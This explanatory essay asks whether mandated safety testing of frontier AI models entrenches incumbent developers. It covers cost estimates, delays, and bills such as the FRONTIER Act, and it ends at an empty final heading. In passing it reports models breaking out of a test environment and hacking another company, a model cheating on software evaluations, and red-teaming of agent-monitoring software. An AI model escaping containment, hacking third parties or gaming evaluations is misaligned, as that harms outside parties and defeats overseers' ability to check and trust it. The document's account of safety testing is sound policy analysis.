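# Do AI testing mandates entrench incumbents? The replies and how well they hold

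## What is the claim that testing mandates protect incumbents?

A testing mandate legally requires the developer of an artificial intelligence model to have the model, or the developer's own safety practices, evaluated or audited for severe risks. Such mandates cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and focus on harms on the scale of a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Lawmakers often identify frontier models by the computation used to train them, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

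Critics say that these testing mandates would protect incumbents, the companies that already sell frontier models, from challengers trying to reach the same position. This outcome is called entrenchment, meaning that incumbents keep a stronger position than they would have had without the rule. The claim is about competition, so critics can make it while agreeing that the dangers are real, and supporters of testing can accept it but think the benefits outweigh the harm to competition.

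### What a mandate asks of a developer

The word "testing" covers duties that differ a good deal in cost and in the power they give to government. The lightest is to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer finds and limits severe risks. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, notes that California and New York already require large developers to publish one and to report serious incidents. Publication alone is not a testing mandate, but a law that requires it can come close to one. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, and the framework must describe how the developer uses a third party to assess its risks.

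Under the same bill, a large developer must also hire an outside auditor each year for a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer does what its framework promises. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer could pass with one that promises little beyond the regulators' minimum.

The bill requires the very largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety practices are adequate. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO mainly examines the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation tests whether the model itself could give serious help with an attack or carry one out. Senators Josh Hawley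 and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandating such evaluations in 2025. Their bill would require developers above a computation threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Government may also have the power to block a release, and it matters whether release is allowed by default. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan explains that under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. A developer could therefore release a model unless an official intervened, whereas under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill it would have to wait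 for the test.

### The argument step by step

Critics seldom spell out the whole argument, but it needs four premises:

1. Testing has a fixed cost, one that does not shrink with the size of the firm.
2. That cost weighs more on challengers than on incumbents.
3. It deters some challengers from entering, or from building models big enough to compete.
4. Incumbents therefore keep more of the market than they otherwise would.

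Suppose, purely for illustration, that evaluators, lawyers and paperwork cost $20 million a year. An incumbent with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.2% of it on compliance; a challenger with revenue of $100 million spends 20%. The burden is plainly unequal. It does not follow that the challenger gives up. If investors have given it $3 billion to train a model, the same $20 million is less than 1% of its budget. And a challenger that does give up changes the market only if it would have won customers from the incumbents. (Cost here includes time as well as money, hence the warning from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, about queues.)

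A separate charge is that incumbents shape the rules in their own favour. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made this charge in an op-ed first published in *The Wall Street Journal*. The firm wrote that AI regulation is publicly justified on safety grounds, but that its true purpose is to suppress open-source development and deter startups. As evidence, it cited a federal advisory board on AI safety with 22 members, none of them from a startup.

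Either claim can be true without the other. Officials with no industry contacts could write a test so expensive that only incumbents can afford it, and an incumbent could lobby hard for a rule that turns out to burden nobody else. Incumbents do back mandates. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a framework for one, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports a top OpenAI executive's endorsement of third-party safety reviews. A company would give that endorsement whether it feared its own technology or wanted a barrier against rivals, so the endorsement is weak evidence of motive and no evidence of a mandate's effect.

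### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes the economics behind the claim, which is that a firm can gain by making its competitors' business more expensive. Predatory pricing, the better-known way to hurt a rival, means selling cheaply until the rival leaves and then raising prices. The predator loses money now for an uncertain gain later, and a large firm loses it faster than its smaller victim. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require those losses. The rival cuts its output, the market price rises, and the dominant firm profits even if the rival never leaves. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

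Their condition for the strategy to be profitable is that the price rises by more than the dominant firm's average cost does. If a standard adds $1 to the incumbent's cost per unit and the rival's retreat raises the price by $3, the incumbent earns an extra $2 per unit at unchanged sales.

Testing fits this account imperfectly. The cost of evaluating a model depends little on how many people later use it, so it gives a challenger already in the market no direct reason to sell less. A fixed cost like this instead affects whether a firm chooses to be in the market at all. Hviid and Olczak (2015) analyzed that choice in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* and found that a firm can profit from higher fixed costs even when its own rise by as much as its rivals', which is not usually true of costs that vary with output.

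In a simple example, an incumbent and a challenger have identical costs. Before fixed costs, each earns $40 million a year if both sell, while a firm that sells alone earns $90 million. (These proportions come from the textbook Cournot model with a straight-line demand curve, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce.) Each firm has fixed costs of $30 million, and a new law adds $12 million for testing.

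| Profit per firm, $ million a year | Both firms sell | Only the incumbent sells |
|---|---|---|
| Before fixed costs | 40 | 90 |
| After existing fixed costs of 30 | 10 | 60 |
| After a further 12 for testing | −2 | 48 |

Before the law, both firms sell and each makes $10 million. After it, the market can no longer support both. If the challenger drops out, the incumbent makes $48 million, nearly five times as much as before, even after paying for the same tests. If testing costs $5 million instead, both firms stay, each makes $5 million less, and the incumbent has good reason to oppose the law. With these numbers, the incumbent gains only if testing costs between $10 million and $50 million. So whether the law entrenches the incumbent depends on how large the testing cost is relative to what a challenger can expect to earn.

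The arithmetic alone doesn't determine which of the two firms leaves. In Hviid and Olczak's account, that depends on expectations. A firm would raise everyone's costs only if it planned to stay, so its rivals conclude that it will stay, and they leave. A frontier developer with paying customers and a working safety team has more tangible reasons to stay.

A later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), lists lobbying for regulation among the ways to disadvantage a rival, and notes that a rule can cost one firm very little to satisfy while greatly raising its competitors' compliance costs. The paper also shows that raising rivals' costs can lower the market price in some cases and increase the rivals' profits in others.

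### Who makes the claim

JD Vance, the US vice president, made the claim most prominently at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he warned that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents, and said that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation very often already have an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", he said, governments should ask whom the regulation serves. As evidence of the cost, he cited the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which he said had left smaller firms with endless legal bills and led some to block European users. Vance was talking about AI regulation in general, and he gave a reason to be suspicious when incumbents ask for it but did not estimate the effect of any rule.

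Sacks was blunter in a reply on X to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, on 14 October 2025, when Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as quoted in Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the industry, or part of it, instead of the public. The first accusation is about who shapes the rules, and the second is about their effect on small firms. Neither is specifically about tests, and California's law, one of the state measures at issue, requires publication and incident reports.

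Andreessen Horowitz has made the economic argument at the greatest length. It has a stake in the outcome because it invests in startups, which it calls "Little Tech". Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argued that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and startups cannot, so rules on building models give large companies another advantage. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argued that compliance diverts startups' money from their products and makes the market more concentrated. Neither essay estimates how much compliance costs. The firm objects more to duties on developers than to testing itself. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, also from the firm, includes an option for a government office to test models for national-security capabilities itself.

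In *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, applied the claim to independent tests. He wrote that only wealthy companies could afford the tests, though he gave no figures, and compared the result to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

Niels Provos, who builds open-source security software, published the most developed version of this argument in July 2026. He criticized Anthropic's proposed framework, which would require outside evaluation and recurring reports from covered developers and would let courts pause future releases. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, evaluators and lawyers. Provos argues that if the law makes these a condition of release, an ordinary overhead becomes a barrier to competitors. The incumbent spends little more than it already does, while a challenger must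 build the same capacity before it is allowed to sell. This closely resembles Salop and Scheffman's product standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

Provos accepts that the framework's thresholds would spare small laboratories. He worries about the well-funded challenger, which would cross them just as it became a serious threat, perhaps before it had any revenue. He also thinks the effect would be the same whatever mix of conviction and self-interest motivated the proposal. He shows that the extra cost to Anthropic would be low. Whether it would be high for a challenger depends on how much of the required apparatus the challenger would have built without the law, which he does not estimate.

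### Where the replies aim

Some defenders of testing say it is cheap compared with training. They accept that it has a fixed cost, but deny that the cost could deter a firm able to pay for a frontier training run. Others point to coverage thresholds, the levels of computation, revenue or spending above which a duty applies, and deny that the burden falls on small challengers at all. Representative Scott Franklin made this argument in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, saying that the FRONTIER Act covers only a handful of companies. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier answered Sacks in the same way over the California law.

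The example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is relevant to the conclusion because if newcomers reach the frontier anyway, incumbents have a weaker hold on the market than critics suppose. Defenders of the argument from good design don't dispute any of the four premises. They say that a careful law can avoid entrenchment and capture, and that the danger of a bad mandate is not a reason to have no mandate.

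All of these arguments should be judged by comparing the market under a testing mandate with what it would have been without one. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive either way, so a market with few firms doesn't prove that a mandate entrenched them. A mandate can also entrench incumbents while their share falls. If their share drops from 80% to 70% after a mandate but would have dropped to 60% without one, the mandate has entrenched them by ten percentage points.

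Without a federal law, AI companies would still face state rules. The FRONTIER Act would displace state requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Trahan names statutes in California, New York and Illinois as the ones the Act is aimed at. Andreessen Horowitz itself holds that a patchwork of state laws makes it harder for startups to compete with large platforms (Ramaswamy and Perault 2026, *The Evidence Gap*). A national mandate could therefore raise some of a challenger's costs and lower others, and only the net change counts towards entrenchment.

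## What does testing cost next to building a frontier model?

The simplest reply to the critics is that testing costs little compared with training. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimated that a high-quality set of evaluations before release would cost about $235,000. That is 0.12% of the roughly $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the roughly $78 million it cost to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Wilson, an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, concluded that the sum was too small to slow a well-funded company. In her view, the cost of training had already concentrated the market, and testing would not change that.

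### The early estimates

Wilson had three kinds of test in mind: red-teaming, in which testers act as malicious users; human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a harmful task; and automated benchmarks, which a computer can run and score. She does not break the $235,000 down, so it is unclear how much of each kind it covers, or whether it is for one release or a year of them. She calls her sums "back-of-the-napkin math" and adds that her conclusion would hold even if they were far off. It would hold fairly well if testing cost ten times as much, since $2.35 million is 1.2% of Gemini's training cost and 3% of GPT-4's. If it cost fifty times as much, the shares would be 6% and 15%, which are harder to dismiss. But her training figures leave out researchers' pay and the cost of running the models, so testing would be a smaller share of the whole project.

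A think tank had published a fuller calculation a year earlier. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the strictest rules then under negotiation for general-purpose models in the European Union, which called for testing with independent experts. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the bill came to about €824,000:

- €362,500 for five extra staff over three months
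- about €101,000 for outside evaluators
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

That was 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. At 10^26 operations, the cost rose to about €1.4 million, but the investment rose to nearly €2 billion, so the share fell to 0.07%.

The share falls so steeply partly because The Future Society assumed that ten times more training computation lengthens internal evaluation by only a third. It also included chip purchases in the investment, although a developer can reuse the chips for later models. The five extra staff were in addition to the red teams the affected companies already had. A challenger with no red team would have to hire one first, so the estimate describes an incumbent's costs better than a newcomer's.

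### An estimate offered as criticism

Critics of mandates have produced few numbers of their own. Rinehart (2025), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, supplied some in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, which examined New York's RAISE bill as it stood in June 2025. That version required testing, regular outside audits and five years of record-keeping for models costing $100 million or more to train. Rinehart asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He presented them as a warning that lawmakers play down compliance costs and took the wide range as a sign that the burden was unpredictable.

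*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites a California assessment that priced a software developer at $91.14 an hour and a lawyer at $100.61. At the developer's wage, the hours required under the New York bill would cost about $98,000 to $256,000 in the first year and about $26,000 to $146,000 in each later year. Legal staff would cost about a tenth more. Rinehart also gives a market rate of $395 an hour for contract engineers, which would raise the top of the first-year range to $1.1 million.

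Even $1.1 million is 1.1% of the $100 million at which the bill began to apply, and the fines Rinehart calculates for a breach start at $5 million. On this comparison, a critic's estimate supports the reply that testing costs little next to building a frontier model.

It is weak support, though. In the earlier article, Rinehart compared language models' guesses with official figures for three other rules. For a federal reporting rule, the official estimate was 333 hours per company, while ChatGPT guessed 280 and Claude 1,140. The guesses were mostly higher than the official numbers, but nobody had measured the true burden, so we can't tell which were closer. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". An estimate in hours also leaves out the cost of computing and the outside auditor's fee.

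A German estimate for a different duty is of a similar order of magnitude. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistical office estimated in 2024 that compliance for a "high-risk" system would cost about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year after that. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends on how people use it, so the estimate is of little use for frontier models in particular.

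### What each part costs now

The Wilson and Rinehart estimates are both out of date, because testers have since moved from short questions to long tasks. A current estimate has to price each component separately. *Required Evaluations*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites one commenter's list of five things that drive the cost of an audit. Three are kinds of human expertise: technical, legal, and knowledge of the social setting. The other two are data and computing.

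**Automated tests and agent tasks.** A benchmark with a fixed list of questions is cheap to run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes methods that cut the computing for such benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. When the model acts as an agent, working through many steps with software tools, the best published methods cut the computing by only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

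The same article puts the cost of one public comparison, nine models on nine agent benchmarks, at about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model for a single pass. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a reliable result needs repeats, and eight runs of the whole comparison would cost about $320,000. PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce twenty research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 for one pass by one agent. Both these benchmarks of general ability and tests of whether an agent can break into a computer network cost money because the agent works for a long time.

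The hardest part of the cost to estimate is how long to let the model work. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, their success rates on a set of private cyber tasks rose substantially. Newer models kept improving as the budget grew by orders of magnitude, while older ones gained less. In later work that also covered software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, AISI found that a fixed budget can understate what agents can do. A cheap test may therefore miss a model's dangerous capabilities. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A set of tests that costs $5,000 at one token budget could cost as much as $500,000 at a hundred times that budget.

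Cottier (2025) argued in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that a thorough and timely evaluation of the newest models' abilities might cost millions of dollars a year, because these models do better the more anyone spends on running them. But the price of running a model at any given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Cottier worried about preparedness because abilities that are expensive to measure today will soon be cheap to use.

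By his figures, a challenger that has only matched last year's frontier could run last year's tests for a ninth of the original cost or less. But the critics worry about challengers that have matched this year's frontier, which get no such discount.

Some tests need expensive materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, an outside evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. Ten would cost up to $1 million. Several developers could share that expense, but only until the flaws became public.

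Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should concentrate on harmful capability uplift, meaning how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it. Measuring that requires trials with human participants, and there seems to be no public price for such a trial. If, for example, 100 people took part for five days at $500 a day, their pay alone would come to $250,000. That is more than Wilson's whole budget, and it doesn't include supervisors or a laboratory.

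The think tank IFP estimates that a technical employee at the US government's testing centre costs about $350,000 a year in total, based on a salary of $195,200. Private developers pay more. In 2023, The Future Society found Anthropic advertising a red-teaming job with a salary alone equivalent to about €425,000.

Building a new set of tests in one field costs a few million euros. The European Commission's AI Office planned to spend €9.08 million on outside help assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The LessWrong forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €1.8 million of that for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and €2 million for cyberattacks. A regulator can use these tests on every developer's models.

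*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful prices for outside audits, at four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system and relies heavily on what the company says, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. At the next, the auditor gathers direct evidence over several months and can catch negligence or cherry-picked results, for $1 million or more. The two highest levels, with continuous access and protection against deliberate deception, could cost several million dollars a year, but one looks very difficult today and the other infeasible. The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to all of these figures. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they know the work but may also gain from a market for it.

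A review of documents alone costs far less. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists a contract worth about £64,000 for an outside review of the AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods. A compliance audit that checked only paperwork might cost close to that. The cost of a mandate depends heavily on how much it requires an auditor to find out, and it can be very low.

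Developers' current payments are a poor guide to any of these costs. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent $8.2 million in 2024. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that 99.7% of its income that year came from donations and none from fees for services. Its work has since become more ambitious. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which one researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software that monitors its agents. Donations made that assessment possible. If the law required developers to hire auditors, they would have to pay for much of this work themselves.

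### A budget for one developer

These prices allow a rough yearly budget. The lean version below has five testing staff and the cheapest outside audit. The thorough version has twenty staff, a deeper audit, human trials and ten purchased software flaws. The team sizes and the cost of the trials are assumptions, chosen only to show the scale.

| Item | Lean, $ million | Thorough, $ million | Basis |
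|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.1 | 1.1 | Nine agent benchmarks and PaperBench, eight runs each; ten times the token budget in the thorough version |
| Unpublished software flaws | 0 | 1.0 | Ten at the top price in Axios |
| Testing staff and red-teamers | 1.8 | 7.0 | Five or twenty people at the IFP rate |
| Human trials | 0 | 1.0 | Assumed |
| Outside audit | 0.3 | 1.0 | The two lower levels in Brundage and colleagues |
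| Legal work and paperwork | 0.1 | 1.1 | Lowest and highest first-year costs from the hours in Rinehart |
| Total | 2.3 | 12.2 | |

The totals are about ten and fifty times Wilson's figure, and staff account for more than half of each. Computing is a small item in both. Epoch AI, a research group that also runs benchmarks, received $600,000 in grant funding for computing in July 2026 (*Support Us*), which suggests that the amount is realistic. But computing is the item most likely to grow. Another tenfold increase in the token budget would add about $10 million and bring the thorough total to $22 million. Several major releases in one year would multiply the computing and audit costs, and would raise staff costs by a smaller factor. A law that required tests during training as well as before release, which some evaluators in the Axios report favour, would have the same effect.

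Public budgets are larger, but they cover many models and a lot of work besides testing. IFP estimates that the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $15 million and would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. That total includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the evaluations, with computing and contractors extra. Britain's AISI has £66 million per financial year, plus priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. If a government agency does the testing, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill proposed, taxpayers may bear much of the cost. Even if the American centre split the whole $13.7 million equally among five developers, each would pay less than $3 million.

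### Cheap compared with what?

A $10 million testing bill is 1% of a $1 billion training run and 10% of a $100 million one. Most of the disagreement about whether testing is cheap is over the cost of building the model, and estimates of that cost vary widely even for a single model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the $41 million figure for training GPT-4 in Epoch AI's database. Wilson used $78 million. The Future Society, which included the purchase of the hardware, estimated €457 million. Wilson's $235,000 is therefore about 0.6%, 0.3% or 0.05% of the cost of GPT-4, depending on the estimate.

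There is less public evidence for newer models. The 2025 paper quotes a 2024 magazine report in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million. He predicted about $1 billion for frontier models trained in 2024, and the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the next generation. These figures are unaudited and come from someone raising money to build such models. If $1 billion is about right, the lean budget is 0.2% of the cost of a training run and the thorough budget is 1.2%. At $10 billion, even the thorough budget is close to 0.1%.

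Wilson expected testing to become cheaper relative to training as training costs rose towards $1 billion. These numbers don't clearly show that it has. A lean programme still costs about the same share of training costs as she calculated in 2024, and a thorough one costs several times that, because the tests have grown along with the models.

Testing can cost more than training for models far smaller than those at the frontier. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites The Well, a benchmark for scientific models, where training one model takes 12 hours on a single chip and the full evaluation requires 80 such runs. The reply that testing costs little next to building a model therefore applies to very large models, and it answers the concern about smaller developers only if the law exempts them.

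The choice of comparison also affects which firm seems to carry the burden. The next table applies the same $10 million bill to two invented companies that train models of equal size. The incumbent's revenue is $10 billion. The challenger's is $100 million, and it has already spent most of its investors' money on chips and research.

| Compared with | Incumbent | Share | Challenger | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
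| Final training run | $1 billion | 1% | $1 billion | 1% |
| A year's research and development | $5 billion | 0.2% | $2.5 billion | 0.4% |
| Revenue | $10 billion | 0.1% | $100 million | 10% |
| Cash in hand at release | $20 billion | 0.05% | $200 million | 5% |

Defenders do best with yearly research spending, which includes failed experiments and salaries and makes testing look trivial for both firms. The final training run gives a larger share, but the same one for each company, so it hides any inequality between them. Critics do best with revenue, but investors pay for a young company's early models, so cash in hand is a better measure of what it can afford. Cash also captures something that the other measures miss, which is that tests before release come at the end of development, when a challenger may have little money left and needs sales to raise more. (Waiting for the results uses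 up cash too.)

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that a model's development cost should include all the technical work behind it, such as discarded training runs and any stronger model whose outputs helped to train it. Otherwise developers can make a model look very cheap, as with the figure of under $6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Even the lean testing budget would be nearly 40% of that figure. Casper and colleagues would leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, including tests for national security dangers. They were writing about legal thresholds and did not want a developer to cross one by testing more. The same rule suits a cost ratio, since it keeps testing from being counted in both the testing cost and the development cost.

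Whether testing costs deter a challenger depends on the profit it expects, so testing's share of development cost doesn't measure deterrence directly. A $10 million testing bill would stop a $1 billion project only if investors expected to make less than $10 million without it, and nobody can forecast a frontier model's profits that precisely. The same bill is more likely to stop a $100 million project, because its expected profit is likely to be smaller.

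Provos argues that an incumbent already does much of what a mandate would require. If the incumbent already pays for everything in the thorough budget except the audit and the paperwork, the law costs it an extra $2.1 million a year, while a newcomer starting from nothing pays $12.2 million. The $10.1 million difference is about 1% of a $1 billion training run. The real difference is probably smaller, because a newcomer that wants to sell to banks or governments may have to do some of this testing anyway.

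## Do delay and uncertainty cost more than the tests?

Those who reply that testing is cheap count only what a developer pays for staff, computing and auditors. Critics can accept those figures and still argue that delay costs more, because a finished model earns nothing while it waits for a result. David Sacks made this argument in August 2026, when he wrote that a regulator for AI would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans get driving licences, and would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that he added that China would not adopt the same constraints. A developer may also not know what will pass, and it risks a penalty or a blocked release if it guesses wrong.

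### What a wait costs

Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites. At that rate, delaying a new model by four weeks would defer at most about $5 billion of sales. The true figure would be much lower, because older models would keep selling during the delay. If the new model would raise sales by a tenth, the delay would defer about $500 million.

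Developers may never receive some of that money. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that developers recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A delay shortens that period if some competitors don't have to wait, which is why Sacks's point about China matters here. If the same rule holds back every competitor for four weeks, the period starts later but lasts about as long.

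A challenger with almost no sales and spending of $1 billion a year goes through about $77 million in four weeks. Not all of that is wasted, since its researchers can work on the next model, but the company has to find the money before the launch brings in any revenue. The thorough testing programme priced earlier came to $12.2 million a year, which this challenger spends in four and a half days, so Sacks is right about the proportions.

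In mid-2026, OpenAI kept its GPT-5.6 model from the general public for 13 days at the US government's request, counting from the date in Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* (2026) to the full launch date in Quartz (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 18 days that June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its first release to outside partners. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

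The table uses the same rates for each of these periods and assumes the challenger has $200 million in the bank when its model is ready.

| Length of wait | Incumbent's deferred sales, at most | Challenger's spending | Share of challenger's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6) | $2.3 billion | $36 million | 18% |
| 18 days (Fable 5) | $3.2 billion | $49 million | 25% |
| 28 days (worked example) | $5.0 billion | $77 million | 38% |
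| 30 days (executive order) | $5.3 billion | $82 million | 41% |
| 90 days (earlier draft) | $16.0 billion | $247 million | 123% |

A delay loses the incumbent more money than the challenger, probably even if the new model adds only a tenth to the incumbent's sales, but it is a greater threat to the challenger's survival. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and it could survive any of these delays. The challenger would survive a one-month delay with damaged finances, but it would run out of money during a 90-day review unless investors put in more while it had nothing new to sell.

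Large developers have also chosen to wait. Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks in November 2026 to work on security, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another company. Both firms chose when to wait, which is easier to bear than a delay that an official imposes just before a launch. Still, few challengers could afford to wait, even at a time they chose.

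### How long testing takes now

Outside testers already examine many models before release. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the non-profit METR spent three weeks testing OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and received its first version four weeks before launch. METR later spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the biosecurity group SecureBio spent eight days on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access to that more recent model on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

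Those three weeks were useful. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied another version, and the testers confirmed before launch that it refused every request. Other preparations could go on in the meantime.

Defenders can't assume that testing under a mandate would take only as long as these durations, because today the developer sets the release date and the testers fit in what they can. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share one connection with other testers and reach its request limit before they can run a large test. The tests also need more and more computing power. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed much of this to companies giving access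 voluntarily, which means that testers have to "stay on their good side". A mandate that gave testers enough time and access would fix this weakness, but it would probably make the wait longer than it is now.

It could also create the queue that Sacks predicts. Suppose a government centre can test two models at once and takes three weeks over each, which lets it handle about 34 models a year. If five developers submit models in the same week, the last result arrives after nine weeks, by which time the challenger in the example has spent $173 million. Developers tend to release models in clusters, since each wants to respond to the others. The centre therefore needs spare capacity for the busy weeks, but a legislature may not fund it if the yearly capacity looks ample.

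*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (carvao, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. This record shows that the centre can evaluate models for companies that volunteer, but not how it would cope if every covered developer had to wait for its answer.

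Experience with testers also gives incumbents a head start. CAISI had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI before it signed the May agreements, and both companies had fixed weaknesses that it found. Suppose a law required 28 days of outside access before each release. OpenAI gave METR 28 days with GPT-5 and SecureBio 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, so it would already have met the requirement in the first case and would have had to start six days earlier in the second. A challenger that had never used an outside tester would have to find one, agree on confidentiality and set up secure access before the 28 days began. The law would therefore delay the incumbent less, even though its requirements would be the same for both firms. Most of the difference would come from the challenger's first release, and it should shrink after that.

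### Not knowing what will pass

A developer can plan for a wait of known length more easily than for a test with an unknown pass mark. The June executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shows how a pass mark can be unknown even under a voluntary scheme. It tells officials to set a classified threshold of cyber capability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order gives no public definition and lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

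Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability shows attackers what to look for and lets developers train their models to do well on it. Publishing the threshold would still leave some doubt. When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating by the model. If a law had set a pass mark for that test, the same model might have passed under one scoring rule and failed under another.

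Uncertainty is worse for a challenger than the average delay suggests. Suppose a test takes four weeks, and one model in five fails and needs eight more weeks of repairs and retesting. The average wait is 5.6 weeks, which costs the challenger $108 million. But a challenger whose model fails waits twelve weeks and spends $231 million, which is more than it has. To be safe, it must raise enough money for the longer wait before it knows whether its model will pass. An incumbent that releases several models a year can treat the occasional failure as a routine expense, and it keeps selling its older models during the delay.

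### Penalties and blocked releases

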